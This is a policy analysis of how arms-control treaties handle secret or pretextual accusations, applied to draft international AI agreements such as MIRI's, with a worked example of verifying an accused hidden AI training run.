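Some violations leave nothing to inspect, so the deciding body has to rely on corroboration. How much this helps depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a violation initially looks 10% likely, and a report of it is five times as likely if it is real as if it is not. One report raises the probability to 36%, two independent reports raise it to 74%, and three raise it to 93%. But if all three trace back to the same informant, the probability should stay at 36%. With Curveball, American officials acted as though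 the probability was at the top of that range when they should have put it near the bottom.

Somebody has to know who the sources are to check whether they are independent. An accuser that says only "three sources" is asking others to trust that they are independent, and Powell's presentation was wrong on that point.

### A few people in a locked room

A confidential panel could test secret evidence. Its members would be a few experienced analysts and scientists from countries outside the dispute, and the accused state could object to particular names. The accuser would bring the original material to a secure room and take it away afterwards. The panel would read it, question the officers who handled any informant, and check whether different reports came from the same source. It would then publish a short statement of which claim it had examined, how strongly the evidence supported it, and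 whether the panel had seen originals or only summaries.

Secret evidence is less likely to leak if fewer people see it. If each person who sees a document has a 1% chance of leaking it, a panel of five has about a 5% chance of a leak. If each of the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board sent three people, the chance would be about 65%. Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. A staff member at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states to hack some of its systems, but kept using them because they still kept everyone else out.

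Trade disputes show that governments will accept something like this. In the long dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, World Trade Organization panels examined commercial secrets that only approved people, including outside lawyers for the other side, could read under strict security rules. Intelligence agencies would be much slower to open their files, because a leak could get an informant killed, while commercial secrets such as prices go out of date.

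A panel reviewing secret evidence cannot see what the accuser leaves out. If three informants described a site as a weapons plant and a fourth described it as a fertiliser factory, the accuser could submit only the first three files. The panel could ask for a signed assurance that nothing important was missing, so that the accuser would at least have to lie to hide such evidence. It could also refuse to endorse any claim unless it had questioned the informants' handlers.

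### An advocate who may not talk to the client

A panel that hears only the accuser may come to adopt the accuser's view. British courts have tried to deal with this problem since 1997, when Parliament created a commission to hear appeals against deportation on national security grounds. In closed hearings, the government shows its secret evidence to the judges and to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of the excluded appellant.

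The special advocate can speak freely to the excluded person before seeing the secret evidence. Afterwards, the two may not discuss the case without the court's permission. The advocate can argue that some of the material is safe to disclose and should go to the excluded person, cross-examine the government's witnesses, and argue in the closed hearing that the evidence is weak. A 2013 law extended closed hearings to civil cases more widely.

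Special advocates can expose mistakes that nobody else would catch. In 2006, one who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the government had given contradictory accounts of the same false passport. The excluded men could not have found this out, because neither had seen both sets of evidence. The example is less reassuring because the discovery depended on one lawyer having both files.

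The main weakness is that the advocate cannot ask the client about the secret evidence. A photograph may look damning until somebody explains that the building is a school. Lord Kerr, a British Supreme Court judge, warned in a 2011 case that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." In 2009, in a case about terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the excluded person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. Later that year, Britain's highest court applied the same principle to other restrictions on suspects. The government often meets this requirement by disclosing the gist, a summary that leaves out the sensitive details.

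A treaty body could keep a list of cleared advocates from neutral countries and let the accused state choose one. The state would brief its advocate at length beforehand, on everything from the layout of its ministries to the names of its officials. Someone who knew Niger's government, for instance, could have exposed the forged uranium letters within a few hours. Intelligence agencies might resist giving the accused state any choice, for fear that it would pick someone who would reveal the evidence. Barring the advocate from contact with the state after the closed session would reduce that risk, but it would also create the weakness the British lawyers complain about.

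### The sanctions Ombudsperson

The United Nations already has an official who reviews secret accusations. The Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, whose assets all countries must freeze. Governments propose names, often based on intelligence. For years, people on the list could not appeal to an independent body, and European judges began to object. The Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 and gave its recommendations real weight in 2011.

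The process takes most of a year. The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments, some of which have agreed to show the office classified material. The Ombudsperson then spends about two months putting the case to the petitioner and hearing the answers. The test is whether there is enough information for a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it, or one of them takes the matter to the full Security Council.

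By 2020, the process had removed more than 50 people and 28 companies and other organisations from the list, and roughly 20 petitions had failed. Neither the committee nor the Council had overruled a recommendation for removal. A body with a tiny staff had therefore persuaded powerful governments to drop dozens of accusations that they or their allies had made.

The success rate does not mean that most of the original accusations were false. People with good cases are more likely to petition, and because the test concerns present circumstances, someone who really did finance al-Qaeda in 2001 but later gave it up can come off the list. The office cannot force a government to share its evidence, but a government that shows the Ombudsperson nothing risks losing the case. The office's independence is a more serious worry. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post from 2018, resigned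 in 2021 after complaining that the UN employed him on a consultant's contract without proper safeguards.

The useful feature for arms control is that, after a recommendation, the accuser needs unanimity or a vote in the Security Council to maintain its charge, so inaction favours the accused. The comparison is limited because the petitioners are individuals and small organisations. No great power had much at stake in keeping most of them listed, whereas it might in a dispute with a rival state.

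### Sealing evidence with a hash

Another suspicion is that the accuser changed its evidence or made it up after the fact. Cryptographic hash functions can help with this. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces a very different fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody should be able to work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or find a second file with the same fingerprint.

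An accuser could use it like this:

1. It puts its evidence into a file *m* and generates a long random number *r*.
2. It computes the hash *h* = H(*r*, *m*) and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
3. It lodges *h* with the treaty's secretariat, which publishes it with the date.
4. Months or years later, it shows *r* and *m* to a panel or to the public.
5. Anyone who has both can recompute the hash. If it matches *h*, the file is the one that existed on that date.

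The random number prevents the accused state from guessing what the file contains. Without it, if the file contained only a building's coordinates, the accused state could hash the coordinates of every building in the country and look for a match. The accuser could also hash each document separately, so that it could later reveal a satellite photograph while keeping an informant's report secret.

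Step 5 works only while no one can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Researchers at Google and a Dutch institute did this in 2017 with SHA-1, an older fingerprint function that much of the internet had relied on. A treaty could require each file to be fingerprinted with two unrelated functions, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

Lodging hashes could have addressed one suspicion about the Iranian documents but not another. Jenkins suspected that somebody might have fabricated supporting evidence in late 2007 because ElBaradei was about to close the file. If the governments concerned had lodged a hash whenever they obtained a document, they could have proved that they held it before then and that nobody had altered it since. But a hash would not have settled the other suspicion, that an exile had forged the first batch in 2004, because forgeries such as the Niger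 letters would pass the same test.

An accuser could also cheat by lodging hashes of a hundred different stories and revealing only the one that turned out to fit. The secretariat could prevent this by linking each hash to a particular accusation and publishing how many the accuser had lodged. Sealing a claim before an inspection would then have a modest benefit, because if the inspection found nothing, the accuser could not claim that it had meant a neighboring building.

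### Answering evidence one has not seen

None of these methods fully answers the objection that an accused state cannot respond to evidence it has not seen. Special advocates and panels can test whether a document is consistent with itself and with other documents, but they cannot supply an innocent explanation that only the accused state knows.

A state can often answer an accusation knowing only the claim, without the evidence behind it. In the *Yinhe* affair, China needed to know which ship and which cargo were suspected, but not who had told the CIA about the chemicals. Opening the containers answered the charge completely. Any accusation about what is in a particular place now can be answered by inspection, and the accuser has to name the place anyway if it wants one.

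The reply is much weaker for accusations about the past or about intentions. Iran could have opened every building it owned and still not have proved that nobody had drawn a warhead on a computer in 2002. In such cases the gist has to include dates, places and the roles of the people involved to be useful, and an accuser that cannot disclose that much should not get a finding. Some true accusations would fail as a result, because disclosing something as small as a date could put an informant's life at risk.

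The stakes at each stage also matter. British judges insisted on disclosure because the government had locked people up or confined them to their homes. An inspection under managed access subjects an innocent state to some days of inconvenience and perhaps the loss of a few secrets. It seems fair to let evidence the accused state hasn't seen justify an inspection, much as a court may grant a search warrant without hearing the suspect, but to demand evidence that the state can answer before anyone declares a breach or imposes sanctions. The comparison with a warrant is imperfect, because a judge who grants one has at least read the informant's statement, while the chemical treaty doesn't require anyone outside the accuser's government to see the underlying evidence.

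## What do draft AI agreements say about unfounded accusations?

The people drafting AI agreements have paid little attention to unfounded accusations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a detailed draft in November 2025 that includes no penalty for such accusations. It lets either the United States or China veto any inspection, which would stop an abusive request but could also stop a sound one. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have proposed letting unusual monitoring data trigger inspections, so that no state would have to accuse another.

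Governments have adopted neither idea. They have signed declarations at AI summits since 2023, and the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. But no international agreement yet gives inspectors the right to check how a country trains its AI models. A government with a complaint about another country's AI industry can publish it or raise it in private talks, but no neutral body will examine it.

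### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all Chinese companies, of relying on American AI models to build their own. The companies had allegedly used distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses, but they said the six companies had done it on a huge scale, through middlemen who hid who was making the requests, and in breach of the American companies' terms of use. They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

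The distillation accusation shows what happens when one AI power accuses another and neither has agreed to let anyone check the claim. It was not an accusation of a treaty violation, though, because no treaty forbids distillation.

The agencies published many details, but few that an outsider could test. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they listed the American models the companies had used and the skills they had copied, such as legal work and software engineering, without providing account records or sample queries as support. One list is also hard to reconcile with its own dates. It covers models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both its models, so this may just be loose drafting, but nobody can require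 the agencies to explain it.

The American companies have more direct evidence, because the queries passed through their systems. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse.

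China denied the US distillation claims but also defended distillation. The Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless, but argued that distillation is common, including among American companies. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies "under the pretext of countering distillation", as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July, the ministry had said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

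Outsiders have tried to fill the gap. That July, American officials made a similar claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, and several researchers objected that there was no evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train rivals (carried by AsiaOne, 2026, as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*). This evidence is useful because readers can accept it without trusting an American agency or company.

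The general charge is therefore probably true. It could also be pretextual, since the United States made it shortly before planned talks between President Trump and President Xi, where AI was expected to come up. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used distillation to argue that China could "never get ahead" in AI. None of this proves an ulterior motive. A neutral body could have settled some of the facts by comparing the American companies' logs with the Chinese companies' training data, but neither side has to hand over its records.

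### How an accusation would proceed under the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft is strict because MIRI expects that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring. Challenge inspections would mainly be for undeclared sites.

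Articles X and XI set out these steps:

1. Any member can raise a concern with the accused state, and must also inform the executive council and the Director-General. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. Any member can request a challenge inspection on "credible information". The council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.
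3. The inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees.
4. The accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
5. The accused state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors.
6. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

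Some of these terms are stricter than those of the chemical weapons treaty, which gives the accused state up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to provide access and does not let them search private cars. But the 24 hours start only when the council approves the request, and Article X sets no deadline for its decision. An accused state that sits on the council will know about the request throughout the debate and can use the time to prepare.

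The article does not define "credible information" or list what a request must contain. The draft leaves many details to later annexes, and its drafters stress that it is only an illustration and that they are not experts in international law. It still deserves close study because real negotiators might well start from a similar text.

### A council of two

Under Article III, the executive council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. If either accuses the other, the accused state can therefore block the inspection. Majority voting would not change this, because a majority of a two-member council is both members. Adding members while keeping the consensus rule would make approval harder, since each new member would also have a veto.

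Scher and colleagues say they modelled the MIRI draft's inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote its rule that every member has the right to request an inspection of any site. That right is valuable mainly because an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote against it. The MIRI draft keeps the right to request an inspection, but a single objection can stop one.

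The veto protects the two great powers completely against abusive requests from each other. It also protects smaller states fairly well, because inspecting a third country requires the support of both rivals, and a pretext that suited the United States would seldom suit China. But either power can also use its veto to shield a real violator. If Japan accused China or a friend of China, for example, China could block the inspection.

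MIRI argues for such a small council on the grounds that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities and that fewer members can change the rules faster. It also thinks any viable agreement would need both countries. There is some historical support for this. In 2001, the United States rejected a biological weapons protocol under which investigators could have entered an American laboratory only with the approval of half the council. But it had earlier signed the INF Treaty, which let the Soviet Union inspect listed American missile sites without asking permission each time. MIRI's figure of 20 inspections a year happens to match that treaty's quota for its first three years, but the treaty entitled each side to 20 inspections, while the MIRI draft only sets 20 as a maximum.

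An accused state could also veto an inspection by rejecting every proposed inspector, even if it had lost the argument in the council or had no seat there. To prevent this, the draft has its technical secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, keep lists of approved inspectors, but it does not specify what happens if a state refuses everyone on the list.

Consensus does have one advantage for the secretariat's independence. The council can recall the Director-General, but presumably only if both powers agree, so neither could force a recall over the other's objection. At the OPCW, the United States needed only enough votes from other members to remove José Bustani as Director-General. Either power could still refuse to renew the Director-General's four-year term. The council members also pay the whole regular budget, so a dispute with either one could leave the secretariat short of money.

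### Evidence that goes to both capitals

Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. If the CIA submitted an informant's report about a hidden Chinese data centre, the body would have to pass it to China. The same would apply to a report from Britain or Japan.

This rule is meant to let both powers check compliance for themselves. It would also let an accused great power see and answer all the evidence the secretariat held against it, which special advocates and confidential panels do not allow. Smaller states would not have this right. The United States would submit only what it was willing to show China, however, so the secretariat would never see the most sensitive evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue that governments share more intelligence with an organisation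 that can keep secrets, and this secretariat could not keep one power's evidence secret from the other.

The rule also conflicts with other parts of the same article. The Coalition Technical Body must protect state secrets, and it may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. A Chinese engineer who reported an illegal training run would have to trust that the promise of anonymity overrode the duty to tell Beijing everything. Even if the engineer's name were left out, Beijing might work out who it was if only five people knew about the run.

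The draft's notes on research restrictions mention a possible remedy, the "third party rule". Intelligence services commonly use this rule when they share information, and it forbids the recipient to pass anything on without the supplier's permission. Applying it to accusations would protect sources, but the accused state could not answer the evidence in full.

### Force without a prior vote

An accuser that cannot get an inspection can still act under Article XII, which allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state or group on "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The member does not need the council's prior approval.

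The threshold for justifying an attack is lower than it sounds, because members must assume under Article II that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. Credible evidence of one secret training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 could be enough, whatever the run's purpose.

The draft agreement tries to prevent abuse by requiring Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, they should come after milder measures such as sanctions. A state may not use them as "a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives". It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. But the statement does not have to include evidence, so a government could act on secret intelligence without showing it to anyone.

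The executive council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions or other measures if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. This finding presumably also needs consensus, so if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country and China considered the attack unjustified, the United States could block the finding. Members also promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the conditions, but only the council could formally rule that an action had failed to meet them.

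As a result, a great power would need its rival's consent to inspect a suspicious building in the rival's territory but could decide alone to destroy it. If the rival refused an inspection, a government with a sound accusation might turn to force. A government using the accusation as a pretext would have little reason to request an inspection at all.

MIRI could reply that the threat of force discourages states from using the veto. An accused state that refused an inspection would risk a missile strike, so an innocent one would usually let the inspectors in. That may be right between cautious governments, but only if the accuser's threat is believable, and a threat to attack a nuclear power over a data centre often would not be. MIRI also points out that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Israel's attacks on Iran and Syria support this.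 But in its draft, MIRI also asks other members to treat such attacks as legitimate.

### Good faith for whistleblowers, but not for states

The MIRI draft's articles on inspections, disputes and Protective Actions contain no penalty for an unfounded request. The council can reprimand a state for violating the agreement, but nothing in these articles makes a frivolous or pretextual request a violation. By contrast, the chemical and test-ban treaties both mention abuse and allow the accuser to be charged costs for it. Article X of the draft protects individual whistleblowers only if they act "in good faith", but does not require this of governments that request an inspection.

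The omission would matter little in a dispute between the United States and China, since each can veto the other's requests. It would matter more if the two powers agreed to inspect a smaller state for reasons of their own. That state would have no council seat, vote or claim to compensation. Its only protections would be its say over the inspectors, the yearly limit and the inspectors' duty to report only what concerns the agreement.

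MIRI's 2026 *Summary* repeats that the council decides unanimously and that challenge inspections follow the chemical treaty's example, but it does not discuss vetoes, abusive requests or the sharing of intelligence. It suggests that the council could serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes, although the United States and China would themselves be the arbitrators of any dispute between them.

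### The version with 15 members

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the draft, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In this version, the council has 15 members and most decisions need only a majority, which removes the accused state's veto.

| | November 2025 report | Book website |
|---|---|---|
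| Council members | The United States and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
| Votes needed for an inspection | All | 8 of 15 |
| Can an accused council member stop it alone? | Yes | No |
| Who approves the inspectors? | The accused and requesting states | The accused and requesting states |
| Yearly limit per country | 20, which the council can change by consensus | 20, which the council can change by majority |
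| Does everything go to the United States and China? | Yes | No such rule |

Under *Article X* of this version, an inspection needs a majority of the whole council, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Unlike the chemical treaty, the website draft lets the accuser and the accused vote. If both have seats and vote on opposite sides, the accuser needs the votes of seven of the other 13 members.

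The permanent seats would help some accusers more than others. If the United States accused China with support from Britain and France, it would need the votes of five of the ten elected members. If China accused the United States with Russia's support, it would need six. The advantage is small, and either accuser would have to persuade several governments outside its own camp. As a check on pretexts, the council vote looks much like the test-ban treaty's approval vote, with a slightly lower threshold (53% of the council instead of 59%).

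If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is the better text for a government with a sound accusation, but it would be harder to get the two countries that matter most to accept it. Eight governments, some with almost no AI industry, could vote to send inspectors to one of either country's secret sites. The accused state would still have to approve the inspectors, so a great power could probably delay them. The website draft's articles on inspections and disputes also include no penalty for unfounded requests.

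### Inspections without an accuser

Uppsala researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari would rather not depend on accusations. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, they studied a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. These figures show what negotiators chose, not what worked, but they help explain why it is awkward for the MIRI draft to put a two-country council in charge of an agreement that is supposed to cover the world.

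Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with a permanent monitoring network, somewhat like the test-ban treaty's sensors. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that companies volunteered. A large enough anomaly, such as a warehouse suddenly drawing as much power as a data centre, would automatically trigger an inspection.

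Their reason is that states do not use formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. That cannot be the whole explanation, because one patron could not have blocked an inspection under the chemical treaty. Fear of retaliation or of finding nothing probably mattered more there. An automatic trigger would help with both fears, since there would be no accuser to retaliate against or to embarrass if the site turned out to be clean. It would also remove the need for secret evidence in every case the network could detect by itself.

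The network could produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a country has 2,000 large industrial sites, one of which contains a hidden, illegal group of chips, and the network checks them all every month. If it flags 90% of real violations and 1% of innocent sites, it will produce about 20 false alarms a month, or 240 a year, which is 12 times the yearly limit in the MIRI draft. Only one alarm in 23 will be real. A stricter trigger that flagged 0.1% of innocent sites would cut the false alarms to 24 a year. If it caught only half of real violations each month, about one alarm in five would be real.

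Governments would therefore have to agree on how sensitive the trigger should be, which the Uppsala team leaves open. They would at least negotiate this before anyone knew which countries it would affect. But countries with large AI industries would know that they had the most to fear from a sensitive trigger, and would probably press for a less sensitive one.

Governments could also act in bad faith by supplying false data. Much of the data on electricity and chip exports would have to come from governments or companies under their control. A violator could understate the power going to a hidden site. An exporting country could invent a shipment of chips to a rival and leave the rival to explain where the chips had gone. Digital signatures, which protect the test-ban network's data from tampering, would not help if the figure was already false when a government entered it.

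Inspectors would be hard to recruit and keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hoped to join one of those companies later would have a reason to avoid offending it, or to be harsh towards its competitors.

The Uppsala proposal also keeps inspections at a state's request, alongside routine and automatically triggered ones. It includes no vote on such requests, no standard of evidence and no penalty for abusing them. A government with a pretext could ignore the monitoring network and ask for an inspection.

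## How would the checks handle an accusation of a hidden AI training run?

If the accuser keeps its evidence secret, most of the checks would treat a sound accusation of a hidden training run the same way as a pretextual one. A secretariat with its own data on electricity and chips could sometimes do better by showing that a building cannot hold what the accuser describes. But much of the equipment it would need does not exist yet, and the accused state could erase a model long before inspectors arrived.

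### One accusation, two versions

Suppose a treaty uses the MIRI draft's limits of 10²⁴ operations for a training run and 16 H100s for an undeclared group of chips. State A accuses State B of training a prohibited model in an undeclared data centre with about 5,000 H100s. A bases the accusation on an intercepted message and a human source, and will not make either public.

In the sound version, both are reliable. B has installed the chips in a former cold store and has been training there for six weeks. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit. At the same efficiency, 5,000 would take about 56 hours, so B has already done 18 times the permitted amount of training.

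In the pretextual version, A gives the address of a laboratory belonging to B's leading AI company, and there is no hidden data centre there. A has overstated what an ambiguous message shows, and A's source has never been inside the laboratory. A wants inspectors to go in because its companies want to learn how the laboratory trains its models.

### What could inspectors check without A's evidence?

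The cold store would be hard to spot from above. Its chips draw about 5 megawatts (MW), and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. That figure rests on one open-source study, whose software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Smaller data centres use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. Ordinary electricity records would show a steady load day and night, but so would those of a real cold store.

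A faster power meter could show more. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which uses less power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's supply cable and looked for this rhythm. From five minutes of readings, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed at least two readings a second, and with only one it caught a third of the runs. Operators can disguise a run, but the most effective disguise tested nearly doubled the computing needed, and a day's monitoring still detected it 87% of the time. No one has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

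In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring the power draw of a real chip. This is encouraging, but they tested only one chip, and inspectors would have to be in the room to take such measurements.

Chip records could show that B had bought chips it never declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work. B's 5,000 chips would be half of one per cent of those, so the records could support A's accusation but could hardly clear B.

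Three other methods work only at sites the inspectors already know about:

- **Network equipment.** Devices could record the data passing between servers and compare it with what the operator says it is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that one such device could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the link between the data centre and the outside world instead, and leaves undeclared chips out of its scope.
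- **Logs.** Chips could sign a record of everything they run. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this, and note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.
- **Re-running declared work.** Inspectors could pick random stretches of a declared training run and repeat them. If the results match, and the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity, there is little room for a secret run. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to detect records designed to fool this test.

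At the laboratory, these methods could help the company show that its declared chips had run only the work it reported. They could not help at the cold store, because B has declared no chips or work there.

Interviews could reveal either kind of violation. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. But a secret project would choose its staff carefully, and would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee each interview to prevent misconduct. The official's presence would also discourage an engineer from B who wanted to talk. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which might help more.

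| Method | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Available now | Few |
| Fast power meter | Tested only in simulation | When the site trains models, and how intensively |
| Chip records | Partial | The location of data centres, which could help an enemy choose targets |
| Network equipment | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Models, data and code |
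| Logs kept by the chips | Present chips are probably too easy to hack | What each chip has run |
| Re-running declared work | Has unsolved technical problems | Models, data and code |
| Interviews | Available now | Whatever the staff know |

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A dispute in the next year or two would therefore depend mostly on satellite data, incomplete chip records and interviews.

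### How quickly could B destroy the evidence?

Chemical weapons can leave traces in a vessel even after it is cleaned, and uranium particles can remain after a building is cleared. But the product of a training run is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that cost about $90 in 2024. B could send the file over a ten-gigabit line in under half an hour, erase the original and continue the run somewhere else.

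The chips are much harder to remove. With eight chips per server, B would have to move 625 servers. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence at the cold store | Time B needs to remove it | Still there after 24 hours? | Still there after 120 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power rhythm of training | Seconds | No | No |
| The model and ordinary logs | Minutes to hours | No | No |
| 625 servers | Days | Mostly | Perhaps not |
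| Heavy power cables and cooling plant | Weeks | Yes | Mostly |
| What the staff remember | Cannot be removed, but B can send the staff away | Yes | Yes |

The chemical treaty's 12 hours' notice and 108-hour limit on access would give B five days before it had to admit inspectors. B could empty the building in that time by removing about five servers an hour, or it could keep the chips running and complete two more training runs of the prohibited size.

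The MIRI draft's 24-hour limit is still far too long to preserve the files, but it might be short enough to preserve the rest of the evidence, because B would have to move 26 servers an hour past officials with the right to search every lorry. However, if B has a seat on the council, it could start packing as soon as A makes its request, before the 24 hours begin.

Inspectors are therefore more likely to prove that B had an undeclared data centre than that it trained a prohibited model. Proof of the data centre would be enough under the MIRI draft, because keeping 5,000 H100s in an undeclared building is itself a breach.

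A declared data centre is a harder case because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the chips that train a cyberweapon can also train a medical model, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors would have to know what the chips had been doing. But Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data needed for checks only briefly, perhaps for days, to protect users' privacy. If the accusation came a month later, the operator might have lawfully deleted the evidence that would have cleared it.

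### The laboratory's secrets are the prize

A visitor to an AI laboratory who copied its model would leave with the company's main product, which is more than the memory of how a plant works that someone might take from a chemical plant.

The chemical treaty's rules on managed access offer little help here. They allow the host to log off its computers, which makes sense in a factory where the evidence is in pipes and tanks. In an AI laboratory, most of the evidence is on the computers. Inspectors who cannot use them can count chips and measure power, but they cannot find out what the chips were used for. But giving inspectors access to the computers may also give A the information it made the accusation to obtain.

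Baker and colleagues suggest testing the company's files on a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would control the machines, and the host would let only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leave the room. This could protect an innocent laboratory quite well, but the two sides would have to build the facility before a dispute arose.

An inspection that finds nothing would also do less to clear B than in a chemical case. Suppose other governments think there is a 50% chance the accusation is true. If inspectors looking for files would miss a real run 80% of the time, an empty search lowers that chance only to 44%. If they are looking for a hall of 5,000 chips and would miss it 20% of the time, an empty search lowers it to 17%. Even then, the inspectors have cleared only one building, and A can say that B moved the chips to another.

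### The two versions meet each check

| Check | Sound accusation (the cold store) | Pretext (the laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking vote | The inspection goes ahead, but B has five days to clear up | The inspection goes ahead |
| Approval vote | Probably fails, because A will not show its evidence | Probably fails, unless A has many allies |
| Two-member council, if A and B are the members | B vetoes the inspection | B vetoes the inspection |
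| Collective finding | Likely if inspectors find the chips, unlikely if they do not | No finding against B, but inspectors have already been inside |
| Independent secretariat | May find support in power and chip data | May refute the claim without a visit |
| Penalty | May deter A from making the accusation | Too small to deter A if the secrets are valuable enough |
| Confidential review of the evidence | Lends the request credibility, at the cost of some delay | Catches a careless pretext but perhaps not a careful one |

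The council would receive almost the same request in both versions, with an address, an estimate of the number of chips and an assurance that A has good intelligence. Its members could not tell the two versions apart, so they would vote according to how much they trusted A. If A and B both had seats, nine friendly members would be enough under the chemical treaty's rule to get A's inspectors into either the cold store or the laboratory.

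An approval vote on the test-ban treaty's model would protect the laboratory better, but it could give B almost four days' warning before the council decided. Nobody could remove the cavity left by an underground nuclear test in that time, but B could empty the cold store by moving seven servers an hour, with no inspectors watching the gate. Even if A won its 30 votes, the inspectors might find only cables.

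If A and B were the United States and China, the MIRI draft would let B veto the inspection whether A's accusation was sound or pretextual. If it was sound, A would have to give up or act alone under the draft's provisions on force. If it was pretextual, the veto would protect the laboratory's secrets, but A could cite it as a sign of guilt.

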